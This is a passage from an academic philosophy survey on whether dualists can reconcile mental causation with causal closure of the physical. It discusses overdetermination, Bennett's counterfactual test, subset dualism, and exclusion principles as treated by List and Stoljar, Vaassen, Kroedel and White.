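White (2018), in *Metaphysical Necessity Dualism*, proposes a tighter connection, on which brain states cannot occur without the experiences they produce. He thinks the charge of coincidence applies only to causes that can occur without each other. When a baseball breaks a window, its left half may also have been enough to break the window, but this is not a remarkable coincidence, because the ball cannot hit the window without its parts. Some physical properties seem to have their powers essentially. For instance, nothing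 could be negatively charged unless it was disposed to attract positive charges. If physical properties also essentially have the power to produce experiences, then a brain state that produces pain could not occur without the pain. The pain could still be distinct from the brain state. But zombies would be impossible, so a dualist who accepted White's view would have to give up one of the main arguments for dualism, which relies on zombies being possible.

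Neither reply fully removes the coincidence. In another case from *Overdetermination and Causal Connections*, one sniper fires and the noise startles a second sniper into firing too. It is no coincidence that both fire, since the first shot caused the second, but it is still remarkable that both bullets reach the victim at the same moment. Similarly, a psychophysical law explains why a pain accompanies the firing of C-fibres, but not why two such different things should both be disposed to cause a wince. For Saad, the coincidence is that the properties that occur together also have the same effects.

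Suppose there are ten kinds of brain state, each causing a different movement, and ten kinds of experience, each disposed to cause a different one of those movements. Psychophysical laws could pair the brain states with the experiences in 3,628,800 (10!) ways. Only one of these pairings gives every experience the same effect as its brain state. On any other pairing, some brain states would cause one movement, such as a wince, while the accompanying experiences caused another, such as a laugh. The movements caused by those experiences would have no sufficient physical cause, so Closure would be false.

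We cannot conclude that the odds against overdeterminist dualism are millions to one, because nobody knows whether the pairings are equally likely. But a dualist who lists the psychophysical laws one by one has no explanation of why the list is the one that preserves Closure. In a footnote, Sider raises the related question of why there should be any interesting patterns at the mental level if mental properties are irreducible, though he is unsure how much force the question has.

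### Additivity

If two people each push a 2-kilogram trolley with a force of 5 newtons, the total force is 10 newtons. Without friction, the trolley accelerates at 5 metres per second squared, twice as fast as it would with one push. Now suppose that a brain state is enough to make a muscle in the cheek pull with a force of 5 newtons, and that a pain is enough to make it pull with 5 newtons too. There are four possibilities when both occur:

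- Both contribute 5 newtons, and the muscle pulls with 10. Physics predicts 5, so Closure is false.
- Each contributes 2.5 newtons. They are then joint causes, and neither produces the whole effect.
- One contributes 5 newtons and the other contributes nothing. Only one of them is then a cause of the pull.
- Both contribute 5 newtons, and the muscle pulls with 5.

Overdeterminists seem to need the last option, on which the contributions do not add up as the two pushes did.

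Bernstein argues in *Overdetermination Underdetermined* that the main difficulty is that removing the mental cause would make no difference to the effect. By contrast, when two rocks break a window, we know that the extra causation comes from the second rock and that it makes the window shatter with more force. She thinks the usual complaints are easier to answer. In her view, it does not matter much that overdetermination would be common, since people have two kidneys, either of which is enough to filter the blood, and nobody finds this suspicious. She also denies that there is an unexplained coincidence, because psychophysical laws explain why mental and physical causes occur together.

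Bernstein imagines a demon who overdetermines the effects of every brain state, to show that redundancy alone is not the problem. When someone's desire for coffee causes them to fetch some, the demon also causes them to fetch it. She thinks this overdetermination would not be puzzling, even though it was everywhere, if scientists could measure exactly what the demon added, as they can with a second rock.

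Bernstein targets non-reductive physicalism, whose defenders can hardly accept an extra mental force because that would look like dualism. Dualists don't have that worry, but they can't accept the force either if they want to keep Closure. According to Saad, a related hallmark of problematic overdetermination is that the way the effect occurs is strangely insensitive to changes in its causes. A window hit by two rocks shatters less violently if one of them is lighter. But if a pain were half as intense and the brain state stayed the same, the wince would not change.

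A dualist might reply that many effects do not grow with their causes. A neuron's impulse, for instance, is the same size however far its inputs exceed the threshold, so if a pain and a physical input were each enough to make the neuron fire, the impulse would be no larger with both. But the two inputs would still add up before the neuron fired, and its voltage would reach the threshold sooner than physics predicts. Closure applies to the voltage as well as to the impulse, so the pain's contribution would violate Closure.

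A more promising reply is to deny that pains contribute amounts of anything. If a city and a state both set a minimum wage of 15 dollars an hour, employers have to pay 15 dollars, not 30, because each law sets a total. Perhaps a psychophysical law similarly sets the total force of the muscle at 5 newtons whenever a certain kind of pain occurs. The physical laws and the state of the brain require the same total, so the force is still 5 newtons.

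This makes overdeterminist dualism consistent, but it suits theories that explain causation in terms of laws or dependence better than theories on which causes produce their effects. Russo (2013) argues in *A Defense of Nonreductive Mental Causation* that overdetermination of behaviour is harmless if causation rests on counterfactual dependence and neural events realise mental ones. Dualists can accept the first condition but not the second. Bernstein doubts that a different theory of causation removes the strangeness of overdetermination.

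### Which cases the charges fit

Bernstein thinks that arguments about overdetermination often confuse two senses of the word. The technical sense is only that an effect has more than one sufficient cause, and the pejorative sense adds that something is wrong with this. Defenders of a theory often say that their kind of overdetermination is not the bad kind, because it is unlike the case of the two rocks. To assess that reply, we need to know which objections apply to which cases.

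| Sufficient causes | Would it be a coincidence if this happened all the time? | Does the second cause add anything to the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Two rocks that hit a window together | Yes, unless something coordinates the throws | Yes, the window shatters with more force |
| Two neurons, either of which would make a third fire in exactly the same way | Yes, unless something explains how they are connected | No |
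| A rock and the particles that compose it | No, because the rock cannot hit the window without them | No, but the rock's force comes from the particles |
| A pain and a brain state, if dualism is true | Laws explain why they occur together, but not why they have the same effects | No |

The charge of additivity failure does not apply to the two rocks, the standard example of overdetermination. It also does not apply to the marksmen in line 6 of the argument for overdeterminist dualism, because the second bullet leaves a second wound. The marksmen example shows that an effect can have two sufficient causes, but not that the second cause can leave the effect exactly as it was.

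Bernstein's two neurons are a closer comparison. She stipulates that removing either one would not change whether or how the third fires. In a real brain, though, we would expect the second neuron to make some difference, such as causing the third to fire slightly earlier. The rock and its particles also have just one effect between them, but this is easy to understand because the rock consists of the particles. A dualist cannot explain the shared effect of a pain and a brain state in this way.

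### Subset dualism

Adam Pautz suggested a way to explain the match between the effects of pains and brain states in 2010, though he did not endorse it. Saad calls the resulting theory subset dualism. It relies on the idea of a causal profile, the set of effects that a property disposes its bearer to produce in various circumstances. The fundamental psychophysical law is:

**Subset Law:** Anything that has a physical property *P* also has every experiential property whose causal profile is a subset of *P*'s.

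Suppose, to simplify greatly, that the causal profile of pain is {wincing, crying out, pulling away}, and that of C-fibre firing is {wincing, crying out, pulling away, slightly warming the surrounding tissue}. Everything in the first set is also in the second, so anyone whose C-fibres fire feels pain. The profile of an itch, say {scratching}, is not a subset of the second set, so a person's C-fibres can fire without that person feeling an itch.

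The theory assumes that experiential properties have causal profiles whether or not anything has those properties. As Pautz pictures it, conscious properties have their powers in "Plato's heaven", a realm of properties that exist independently of the things that have them. In this picture, complex creatures then evolved physical properties whose powers matched those of certain conscious properties, and came to have those conscious properties as a result.

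If this is right, it is not a coincidence that a pain has the same effects as the brain state it accompanies, because the Subset Law produces an experience only where a physical property already has all the powers in the experience's profile. Similarly, if a theatre hires understudies only if they already know the part, it is no surprise that every understudy knows the same lines as the actor they might replace. In the example of the ten brain states and ten experiences, the law determines the one matching pairing out of 3,628,800 with a single rule instead of ten separate ones.

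The law does not explain why wincing belongs to the profile of pain rather than that of pleasure, which is part of the problem of psychophysical harmony. It also has odd consequences unless we restrict which profiles experiences can have. The empty set is a subset of every set, so if there were an experiential property with no powers, everything with any physical property would have it, including rocks. And if the profile of a mild pain were {wincing}, anyone with severe pain would have the mild pain too. A subset dualist can avoid these results by denying that any experience has an empty profile and by making the profiles more specific. For example, a mild pain might be disposed to cause a slight wince and a report that the pain is mild, neither of which belongs to the profile of the brain state behind severe pain.

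The law that removes the coincidence also guarantees overdetermination:

1. A pain occurs only if its causal profile is a subset of the profile of some physical property that the person has.
2. So whatever the pain is disposed to cause in the circumstances, the physical property is disposed to cause too.
3. When the pain causes a wince, the physical state therefore causes it as well.
4. The pain and the physical state are distinct.
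5. So the wince has both a physical cause and a non-physical one.

The same reasoning applies to every effect of every experience. An experience could have an effect of its own only if its profile contained something missing from the physical property's profile, but then the law would not have produced that experience. Subset dualism therefore conflicts with Non-Overdetermination as much as any theory could. The experiences respect Closure as long as the physical states do.

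The Subset Law doesn't help with additivity either. The pain and the brain state are each disposed to make the muscle pull with 5 newtons, and together they still make it pull with 5. A subset dualist might say that the pain and the brain state share a single power. Bernstein considers a similar claim from physicalists who hold that the powers of a mental property are a subset of the powers of a physical one. She agrees that this avoids redundancy, because there is only one set of powers. But she thinks it also leaves the mental property with no causal work of its own, since the powers come from the physical property. Dualists would also have to explain how two properties could share a single power if neither is identical with the other or grounded in it.

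## Whether two sufficient causes always overdetermine their effect

Overdeterminist dualists accept that a wince with two sufficient causes is overdetermined. Compatibilists about causes deny this because they reject the exclusion principle, the principle that an effect has at most one sufficient cause at a time unless it is overdetermined. Most compatibilists are physicalists, so dualists need to know whether they can use the same reply.

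In *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?*, List and Stoljar discuss Stephen Yablo's well-known counterexample to the principle. Sophie, a pigeon, has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet card, and she pecks. Most people would say that she pecked because the card was red. But the card's being scarlet was also enough, in the circumstances, to make her peck. Being red and being scarlet are different properties, since a crimson card is red but not scarlet. The peck therefore seems to have two sufficient causes, yet it doesn't seem overdetermined in the way that a death from two bullets is.

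The example shows that two different sufficient causes need not overdetermine their effect. It does not yet help a dualist, because nothing can be scarlet without being red, but dualists usually think a brain state could occur without the pain that accompanies it.

### Bennett's test for overdetermination

Compatibilists owe an explanation of why the exclusion principle fails, and Bennett bases hers on what overdetermination requires. She proposes that a pain and a brain state overdetermine a wince only if both of these conditionals are true:

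- **Pain Alone:** If the pain had occurred without the brain state, the wince would still have occurred.
- **Brain Alone:** If the brain state had occurred without the pain, the wince would still have occurred.

Bennett adds that both suppositions must be possible. Philosophers usually count a conditional as "vacuously" true if what it supposes is impossible. A scarlet card must be red, so it is vacuously true that Sophie would have pecked at a card that was scarlet but not red, and also vacuously true that she would not have. We cannot learn what causes what from such conditionals, so Bennett does not count them. Sophie's peck therefore fails her requirement and is not overdetermined.

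The same test gives the expected results in simpler cases:

| Case | Would the effect have occurred with A but not B? | Would it have occurred with B but not A? |
|---|---|---|
| Sole cause: someone strikes a match (A) while a neighbour whistles (B), and the match lights | Yes | No |
| Joint causes: two jurors (A and B) vote to convict, and the court requires them to agree | No | No |
| One event under two names: Princip's first shot (A) and the first shot Princip fired (B) | The supposition is impossible | The supposition is impossible |
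| Firing squad: two marksmen (A and B) each fire a fatal bullet | Yes | Yes |

The jury example in *The Exclusion Problem* shows that an effect can have two causes at once without being overdetermined. This does not refute the exclusion principle as Bennett states it, because the principle is about causes that are each sufficient for the effect. The shots in the firing squad example meet that condition, but neither vote in the jury example was sufficient by itself.

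The test states only a necessary condition for overdetermination. Cases of preemption can meet it too, since the soldiers would have advanced on either the major's order or the sergeant's alone. Bennett therefore also requires that each event actually be a sufficient cause.

Martin Jones suggested a case that seems to be overdetermined even though it fails the test. Billy and Suzy make up a firing squad, and Billy, who stands closer to the victim, does not want to be the only killer. He waits a split second to see whether Suzy fires. If she does, he shoots the victim. Otherwise, he shoots into the air. Both bullets strike at the same moment. But if Billy had fired without Suzy, the victim would have lived. Bennett replies that the relevant cause is Billy's firing at the victim, or the later arrival of his bullet. Either would have killed the victim even if Suzy had not fired, so the case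 is a weak objection to the test.

### Why dualists cannot use the physicalist's reply

Bennett argues that physicalists can show that a wince fails the test, while dualists cannot. How a physicalist does so depends on how much "the brain state" includes. It might include everything needed to guarantee the wince, such as how the nerves are connected and what the rest of the body is doing. A physicalist will say that such a complete physical state could not occur without the pain, so Brain Alone is only vacuously true.

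Alternatively, the brain state might be only the firing of some C-fibres. This could occur without pain even if physicalism is true, for instance if the fibres were in a petri dish. But C-fibres in a dish would not make anybody wince, so Brain Alone is false on this reading.

The second half of this argument assumes that any surrounding conditions C-fibre firing needs in order to be painful are also needed for it to cause a wince. That may be wrong. If a reflex could produce the wince through a separate pathway, damage elsewhere in the brain might remove the pain but not the wince. Brain Alone would then be true for physicalists too, at least when the brain state is only the firing of the C-fibres. The first half of the argument would still hold, because a complete enough physical state would guarantee the pain.

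To see why dualists are in a different position, we need a way to decide what would have happened if things had been different. On David Lewis's account, we consider the possible worlds most like ours in which the supposition is true. His rules for ranking these worlds give the most weight to avoiding large, widespread violations of our laws of nature, then to preserving as much as possible of what actually happened, and the least to avoiding small, local violations.

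Dualists who believe in contingent psychophysical laws think that the brain state could have occurred without the pain. In the nearest world where this happens, one small violation of a psychophysical law removes this particular pain, and nothing physical needs to change. If Closure is true, the brain state is still sufficient for the wince, so the person still winces. Bennett concludes that Brain Alone is true for a dualist, and not vacuously.

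Dualists cannot easily deny Pain Alone either. They think pains could occur without brain states, so its supposition is possible. If they say the wince might not have occurred in that case, they suggest that the pain was not sufficient for it and needed the brain state's help. The wince therefore meets Bennett's condition for overdetermination, and dualists have no reason to treat it as an exception to the exclusion principle.

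One could reject Lewis's ranking and count any world where our laws hold as nearer than any world where they fail. Then, if the pain had not occurred, the brain state would not have occurred. Bennett replies that this would give the wrong results elsewhere. Suppose that low air pressure makes a barometer fall and then brings a storm. On this view, if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would have been higher and there would have been no storm. Anyone who explained causation through such conditionals would have to say that the barometer caused the storm. Lewis's ranking avoids this because, in the nearest worlds where the barometer does not fall, it sticks and the weather stays the same.

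### Three ways for two properties to be distinct

List and Stoljar defend dualism by asking what "distinct" means in the exclusion principle. They define three kinds of distinctness:

| Kind of distinctness | Condition for two properties to be distinct | Red and scarlet | Pain and brain state, on standard dualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | They are not the same property | Distinct | Distinct |
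| Metaphysical | Each can occur without the other in some possible world | Not distinct | Distinct |
| Nomological | Each can occur without the other under our laws of nature | Not distinct | Not distinct |

The exclusion argument involves four claims: a pain causes a wince, a brain state causes the same wince, the pain is distinct from the brain state, and nothing distinct from the brain state causes the wince. By "causes", List and Stoljar mean "is a sufficient cause of". They prove that these claims are inconsistent if and only if the kind of distinctness in the fourth claim is at least as fine-grained as the kind in the third, so that any two properties distinct in the dualist's sense are also distinct in the exclusion principle's sense. Otherwise, a pain could be distinct from a brain state in the dualist's sense without falling under the principle.

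Physicalists can use this result about Sophie to argue that the exclusion principle applies only to metaphysically distinct causes. They say that pain and its physical basis are only numerically distinct, as red and scarlet are. Dualists say that the pain and the brain state are metaphysically distinct, but List and Stoljar propose that dualists can restrict the principle further, to nomologically distinct causes. The principle would then not apply to the pain and the brain state, since psychophysical laws tie them together.

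This makes dualism consistent with a version of the exclusion principle, but we also need a reason to prefer that version. List and Stoljar ask us to imagine two properties, *F* and *F\**, that occur together in every world with our laws. Each occurs without the other in some remote world. They think causal facts in our world should not depend on such remote possibilities, so if *F* is sufficient for some effect, it would be implausible to deny that *F\** is sufficient too.

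They add two examples. In one, a group of neurons has two properties that always occur together in human biology but could occur separately in a different biology. Each property seems sufficient for a wince. In the other, a university's rules ensure that its most successful professors always decide who gets tenure, a permanent post. The professors turn down a junior lecturer, who loses his job. Both the professors' judgment and the university's decision seem to cause the loss, although under other rules either could have occurred without the other.

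The argument about *F* and *F\** is weaker than it looks. A firing neuron carries an electric current, which produces a faint magnetic field. The laws of electromagnetism connect the two, but they do not settle whether both make the next neuron fire. Likewise, an epiphenomenalist accepts that a law connects pains with brain states but denies that pains cause anything. List and Stoljar need not say that everything lawfully connected with a cause is itself a cause, only that such a connection can keep two causes from competing when there are other grounds for counting both as causes. But the same laws could hold whether or not pains cause winces, so a dualist has to find those grounds elsewhere.

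List and Stoljar answer the argument that pain cannot cause a wince if the brain state does. They acknowledge that this does not answer the more modest argument that, once we know the brain state causes the wince, we have no reason to believe the pain does too.

### Vaassen's weaker exclusion principle

Vaassen, in *Dualism and Exclusion*, accepts that metaphysically distinct causes can share an effect, and uses the tenure example to explain why. If the professors had still voted against the lecturer but the university had not turned him down, the university's rules would have had to be different. Different rules would have affected other appointments too, so different people would have been teaching different courses, and unsuccessful applicants would have moved to different cities. That world is rather unlike ours, so the nearest world where the university does not turn the lecturer down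 is one where the professors vote differently, and in that world he keeps his job. His losing the job therefore depends on both the professors' vote and the university's decision.

Pain is different if its only connection with the brain is an ordinary psychophysical law. A single local violation of that law can remove the pain and leave everything physical unchanged, including the wince. Removing the brain state removes the wince too, so the wince depends on the brain state but not on the pain.

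Vaassen calls a relation "tight" if it takes more than a small, local violation of law to have one thing without the other. The professors' vote and the university's decision are tightly related in this sense. Vaassen then proposes a principle that spares the professors but not the pain:

**Weak Exclusion** is the principle that if an effect has a sufficient cause, nothing that this cause necessitates only through a law of nature, without a tight relation between the two, also causes the effect at that time.

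This principle conflicts with standard dualism if the pain causes the wince and the wince has a sufficient physical cause. List and Stoljar have therefore shown that one version of the exclusion argument fails, but not that every version does.

Vaassen's reason for believing Weak Exclusion relies on the assumption that an effect depends on each of its causes unless it is overdetermined. That assumption is too strong. When one rock reaches a window just before another, the breakage does not depend on the throw that caused it. A dependence theorist can handle this case by pointing to a chain of events between the throw and the breakage, each depending on the one before. It is hard to see what chain could connect a pain with a wince if every physical event would have been the same without the pain. But if we accept the assumption, we can infer directly that the pain is not a cause, and the exclusion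 principle adds little. The real difficulty for standard dualists is that the wince does not seem to depend on the pain.

### Psychophysical laws that are harder to break

A dualist can restore the dependence by holding that psychophysical laws could not have failed as easily as ordinary laws of nature. In *The Exclusion Problem*, Kroedel defends a view of this kind, super-nomological dualism, on which any world where a psychophysical law fails is further from ours than any world where only ordinary laws fail. Kroedel revises Lewis's ranking of worlds only for the laws that connect mind and brain, so the revision does not imply that barometers cause storms.

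White sets out the resulting argument. A physical basis of a pain is any physical state that would produce a pain of that kind.

1. If none of the pain's physical bases had occurred, the wince would not have occurred.
2. If the pain had not occurred, none of its physical bases would have occurred.
3. If none of its physical bases had occurred, the pain would not have occurred.
4. So if the pain had not occurred, the wince would not have occurred.

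The special status of the psychophysical laws supports lines 2 and 3. Removing the pain while keeping its basis would break one of those laws, and so would removing every basis while keeping the pain. Line 3 is needed because chaining conditionals of this kind is not always valid. Together, lines 2 and 3 imply that the nearest worlds without the pain are the nearest worlds without any of its bases, and by line 1 there is no wince in those worlds. If dependence of this kind is enough for causation, the pain causes the wince.

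Kroedel still has to deal with Bennett's test. He grants that Brain Alone is true, because the brain state could occur without the pain only if a psychophysical law failed. If that law failed, nothing physical would have to change as well, so the wince would still follow. The special laws ensure that the pain and the brain state would have been absent together, but they do not make Brain Alone false.

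Kroedel instead argues against Pain Alone. His example is a headache that makes someone reach for an aspirin. If the headache had occurred without the firing of C-fibres, some other physical basis would have had to produce it. Suppose the nearest alternative involves implanting "x-fibres", which humans lack. Implanting them might disrupt the connections from the brain to the arm, so the hand might not move. Pain Alone would then be false, and the movement would not be overdetermined. Kroedel admits that this depends on what the other physical bases of headaches are and how easily they could have replaced the C-fibres. If a slightly different pattern of firing in the same brain would have produced both the headache and the movement, the reply fails.

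Kroedel falls back on accepting that the movement is overdetermined but denying that it resembles a death by firing squad. If one marksman had not fired, the victim would still have died. On his view, the hand would not have moved if either the headache or the C-fibre firing had been absent. These two conditionals can be true together with Pain Alone and Brain Alone, although they may seem to contradict them. Suppose that two sisters always travel together and each has a key to a cottage. If Anna had not come, Beth would not have come either, and the door would have stayed locked. But if Beth had come without Anna, she would have opened it. The same is true with their names reversed.

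The fallback supports counting the headache as a cause in a way that standard dualism cannot, but it assumes that the psychophysical laws have the special status Kroedel gives them. White thinks this assumption is ad hoc. Kroedel answers that dualists already believe the mind is special and may reasonably adopt the assumption to save mental causation. He also suggests that it explains why some violations of psychophysical laws are especially hard to imagine. White replies that many people find zombies easier to imagine than an apple absorbing a poodle, which would break only physical laws. He adds that if dualists can save mental causation only by inventing a special status for some laws, they should become less confident in dualism or in mental causation.

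### Making the laws metaphysically necessary

White takes the psychophysical laws to be metaphysically necessary. He supports this with an argument from the philosopher Jessica Wilson. Physicists suspect that the fundamental forces become a single force at high energies. Wilson suggests that in that case the laws governing them are necessarily connected, and that any laws governing non-physical properties would be connected with them too. So if some of our laws are metaphysically necessary, all of them are. This argument avoids Kroedel's special treatment of the mind, but the step from the unity of physical forces to the unity of physical and psychophysical laws is speculative, because nobody has evidence that whatever produces pain is at bottom the same as a physical force such as electromagnetism.

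If White is right, a complete enough physical basis cannot occur without the pain. Brain Alone is then vacuously true, just as it is for many physicalists. Bennett concedes that dualists who hold such a view may use her solution, which depends on the necessary connection and not on physicalism itself. But she doubts that the view is coherent, because she cannot see how a property could be genuinely distinct from a physical property and yet accompany it in every possible world. She adds that these dualists, like physicalists, must explain why zombies seem possible.

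White accepts that zombies are impossible but says that we can conceive of them, because we can conceive of things that cannot happen. He thinks dualists need to claim only that the mind is not identical with anything physical and cannot be fully explained in physical terms. A brain state might necessarily produce a pain even though nobody could deduce the pain from the physical facts. White also allows that minds without bodies may be possible, because a law that a brain state always produces pain does not imply that only a brain state can produce it. These replies make the view consistent, but its defenders still need reasons other than the zombie argument to believe that pain is non-physical.

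A necessary connection also does not show that the pain causes anything, and White acknowledges that his laws are compatible with epiphenomenalism. He therefore suggests, following Lowe, that a mental cause makes its effect less of a coincidence. The physical route from a brain state to an action involves many steps, any of which could easily have gone wrong. An intention could have led to the same action by many physical routes, so White thinks that the nearest possible world with the intention but not the action is further from ours than the nearest one with the brain state but not the action.

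This conflicts with White's own laws. If the brain state cannot occur without the intention, every world that contains the brain state but not the action also contains the intention. So the intention cannot be more reliably connected with the action in the way White describes. He could say instead that a slightly different brain state would have produced the same intention and the same action. That may well be true, but it does not explain what the intention adds to the brain state that actually occurred.

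### Can a mental cause displace a physical one?

Some philosophers use a similar thought to argue that the mental state, rather than its physical rival, can be the cause of the effect. Christian List and Peter Menzies developed this view in 2009, using an account of causation as difference-making. A state makes a difference to an effect when the effect would occur if the state were present and would not occur if the state were absent. The redness of Sophie's card made a difference, because she would not have pecked at a blue one. The card's being scarlet did not, because if it had not been scarlet it might well have been crimson, and she would still have pecked at it. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, quote Yablo's idea that causes should be "commensurate with their effects", with enough relevant detail but not too much irrelevant detail.

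Menzies applied this to the mind. Suppose a man intends to move his hand, a neural state called N47 realises the intention, and the hand moves. His hand would not have moved without the intention, but it would have moved without N47, because he would have had the same intention through a slightly different state, N48. So the intention makes a difference to the movement and N47 does not. Menzies called this "downward" exclusion, because the intention excludes the more detailed state below it. Both can be causes only in the exceptional case where the movement depends on exactly how the brain realises the intention.

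Bermúdez and Cahen object that this breaches Closure, since N47 is no longer a physical cause of the movement. Menzies accepted that physical effects "need not always have physical difference-making causes", but Bermúdez and Cahen think a physicalist should not accept this. They consider two ways Menzies could avoid it. He could say that mental causes always depend on their exact realisation, but this would conflict with the idea that different neural states can realise one intention, which is a main reason for being a non-reductive physicalist. Or he could weaken Closure to require only a sufficient physical state, not a physical cause. They reply that either the intention explains the movement, in which case physics leaves something unexplained, or N47 explains it although the hand would have moved without N47.

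The objection leaves out a third physical candidate, the broader state of being in N47, N48 or any other neural state that would have moved the hand in the same way. This state is physical if its members are. The hand moved while the man was in it, and would not have moved if he had been in no such state. The broader state therefore seems to make a difference, and Closure can be true of difference-makers. Covering many different neural states need not prevent it from being a real cause, since red covers many shades and we still accept that redness can make a pigeon peck.

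This reply saves Closure by restoring the competition. A dualist who wanted the pain to displace the physical cause must now explain why it displaces both N47 and the broader physical state. Standard dualists face an earlier problem, because on Lewis's ranking of worlds, the nearest world without the pain still contains the brain state and the wince, so the pain fails the second condition for making a difference. List and Stoljar describe the two conditionals for pain as relatively unproblematic, which is right if physicalism is true. Dualists can say the same only if they adopt laws like Kroedel's or White's, or a different ranking.

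### Where the theory of causation matters

Bennett argues that treating causation as dependence rather than production is not enough to undermine the exclusion principle. Philosophers who favour dependence still accept that a firing squad can overdetermine a death, and they revise their theories to allow for such cases. On any such theory, then, some effects with two causes must be overdetermined and others not. The difference depends on how the two causes are related to each other, which is not part of a theory of causation. So whether a wince passes Bennett's test depends on the status of psychophysical laws and the ranking of possible worlds, whichever theory of causation is true.

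Production does make compatibilism harder for dualists, however. A physicalist can say that a pain and a brain state make a single transfer of energy between them, just as a statue and its clay have a single mass, not two that add up. Kroedel doubts that a dualist can say this. The statue and the clay share a mass because they are so closely related, whereas on standard dualism the brain state could have existed without the pain.

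He also argues that production is a poor account of how bodies move. When a nerve makes a muscle contract, it causes the release of calcium. The calcium removes an obstruction that was keeping two proteins, actin and myosin, from binding, and the energy for the contraction comes from another molecule, ATP. If causation required a transfer from cause to effect, the brain would not cause the contraction either. An opponent of dualism who uses this requirement to rule out the pain as a cause therefore risks ruling out the brain state too.

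The answer also depends on what "sufficient" means. Kroedel considers a definition on which a sufficient cause must belong to a set of events that is enough to produce the effect, but would no longer be enough if any member were removed. For a dualist, the C-fibre firing and the background conditions are already enough to move the hand towards the aspirin. Adding the headache makes the set larger than it needs to be, so the headache is not a sufficient cause. Kroedel concedes this but denies that it threatens his view, because on his account the movement depends on the headache, which is enough to make the headache a cause. The definition also has trouble with muscles, since the calcium does not belong to any such set either. Efficacy requires only that experiences be causes, so a dualist can deny that they are sufficient causes. But the dualist must still reject Saad's Non-Overdetermination,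 because it forbids any non-physical cause alongside the physical one.

Weslake examines the exclusion principle within interventionism, a theory that explains causes by what would happen if someone changed one thing while holding others fixed. He finds that the best version of interventionism makes the principle false, but that this also reveals a weakness in interventionism. Two variables can appear in the same causal model only if they can be set independently. If the physical metaphysically necessitates the mental, nobody could change a pain while holding its complete physical basis fixed, so that comparison never arises. Weslake is defending physicalists, and his definitions look much less favourable to a standard dualist, who holds that it is possible to remove the pain and leave its physical basis unchanged. If Closure is true, doing so would not change the wince, which suggests that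 the pain was not a cause.

*No Stable Middle Ground* (2026) poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks the double causation of behaviour is harmless. If the physical state is sufficient, the mental cause is redundant, and if it is not sufficient, Closure is false. The paper adds that making a difference is not enough for genuine efficacy. A physicalist can answer that a cause is redundant only if we could remove it and leave the other cause in place. We could not, for example, remove a card's redness and leave it scarlet. Standard dualists cannot give this answer, because they think we could in principle remove a pain and leave the brain state as it was.

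Vaassen has since become more optimistic about dualism. *Mental Causation for Standard Dualists* (2023) argues that, given current trends in the philosophy of causation, mental phenomena stand a good chance of being causes even if dualists leave their psychophysical laws as they are. A theory of causation could well have this result if it did not require a wince to depend on a pain in the way that Lewis's ranking rules out. Standard dualists would then have Efficacy, but they would still need a separate reason to deny that the wince is overdetermined, because Brain Alone would remain true.

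## Keeping behaviour as physics predicts while experiences do the causing

Compatibilists and their critics agree that the brain state causes the wince, but disagree about whether the pain can cause it too. Some dualists reject the claim both sides accept, and think that the brain state makes the wince inevitable but the pain causes it, either alone or with the brain state's help. People would then behave just as physics predicts, and experiences would cause some of their behaviour without overdetermining it.

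This conflicts with Closure, because the wince would lack the unbroken line of sufficient physical causes that Closure requires. Saad therefore replaces Closure with a weaker claim:

**Observational Closure:** There are no observable violations of Closure.

A violation of Closure is observable if the laws of nature permit an experiment, of the kind physicists and neuroscientists perform, that would reveal it, however difficult that experiment would be. For example, we may never be able to put an isolated person into a superposition of two experiences, but if the laws permit it and the result would reveal a violation, that violation is observable. Suppose instead that a brain state could not produce a wince unless a pain accompanied it. This would not be observable, because testing it would require producing the brain state without the pain, which the psychophysical laws forbid.

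Saad adopts this claim to find out what dualists could say if the evidence for Closure turned out to be impeccable. He thinks it is also worthwhile for dualists to adopt a weaker constraint and respect only the evidence we have now.

Saad argues that even if no possible experiment could detect a violation of Closure, we should not dismiss dualist theories that violate it before comparing them with the alternatives. He compares them to Newton's theory, on which every object has an absolute velocity, a speed and direction relative to space itself. No experiment can reveal absolute velocity, since a ball dropped in the cabin of a smoothly moving ship falls just as it would in harbour. Most philosophers of physics now do without absolute velocity, but it would have been hasty to drop it before comparing Newton's theory with its rivals.

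The example is awkward for him because physicists eventually gave up the hidden structure, absolute velocity. But they had no other reason to believe in it, whereas a dualist who gives up the causal role of pain has to accept epiphenomenalism.

### Guaranteeing an effect without causing it

Saad takes his central distinction from Robert Koons and George Bealer, who edited a 2010 collection of essays against materialism. They distinguish two principles that people conflate under the name "closure". On the weaker principle, for every physical event that has a cause, there is a physical event that guarantees it by law. On the stronger one, every such event has a sufficient physical cause. Koons and Bealer think that physics might justify the weaker principle, which allows non-physical causes.

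One event can guarantee another without causing it. Given the laws of nature and the Earth's rotation, sunrise in London guarantees sunrise in New York about five hours later, but does not cause it. In Saad's terms, the London sunrise is nomically sufficient for the New York sunrise. To be causally sufficient, it would have to guarantee the New York sunrise by contributing causally to it.

One sunrise guarantees the next without causing it, because the Earth's rotation is responsible for both. A brain state could instead guarantee a wince by guaranteeing a pain that causes the wince or helps to cause it. A scientist who knew the laws could then predict the wince from the brain state without mentioning the pain.

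Saad finds it plausible that physics is a good guide to what guarantees what, but a poor guide to which of the guaranteeing states are causes. Philosophers who disagree about whether fundamental physics contains any causation still agree about its laws.

Physiologists have better evidence about causes, because they can stimulate a nerve and watch a muscle contract. But this does not settle whether pain was a step in between. When they stimulate pain fibres in a conscious volunteer, they produce both a pain and a wince, and they cannot repeat the experiment with the same brain state but no pain.

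### Joint causation

Saad finds two proposals on which experiences and brain states act together. Chiwook Won proposes that a law of nature makes a mental state accompany its physical basis, and that the basis could not produce its usual effects without the mental state. A pain and a brain state together cause a wince, just as an anvil and a brick on a scale together cause a reading of 53 kilograms.

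Lowe reaches a similar view by thinking about coincidence. Suppose a man is walking to a well when the wind blows a slate off a neighbour's roof and it kills him. His death is a coincidence because independent chains of causes put him there and brought down the slate. If a jealous neighbour had set a tripwire to release the slate, the man would have brought it down himself, and his death would not have been a coincidence.

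Lowe claims that bodily movements look like coincidences to a neuroscientist. Anyone who traces the causes of an arm movement back into the brain finds a mass of branching neural events, and can no longer see what made the branches all converge on one movement. Lowe suggests that a mental event, such as a choice, connects these events as the tripwire connects the man and the slate.

In one version of the model, the movement has a sufficient physical cause before the choice and another after it, but none at the moment of choice. In a bolder version, every immediate cause of a physical event is physical, and the choice causes the fact that these neural events cause this movement. Lowe tries to show that this makes sense by imagining a physical universe with no first event. God could not start such a universe by causing its first event, but could still choose that it exist, along with all its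 causal relations.

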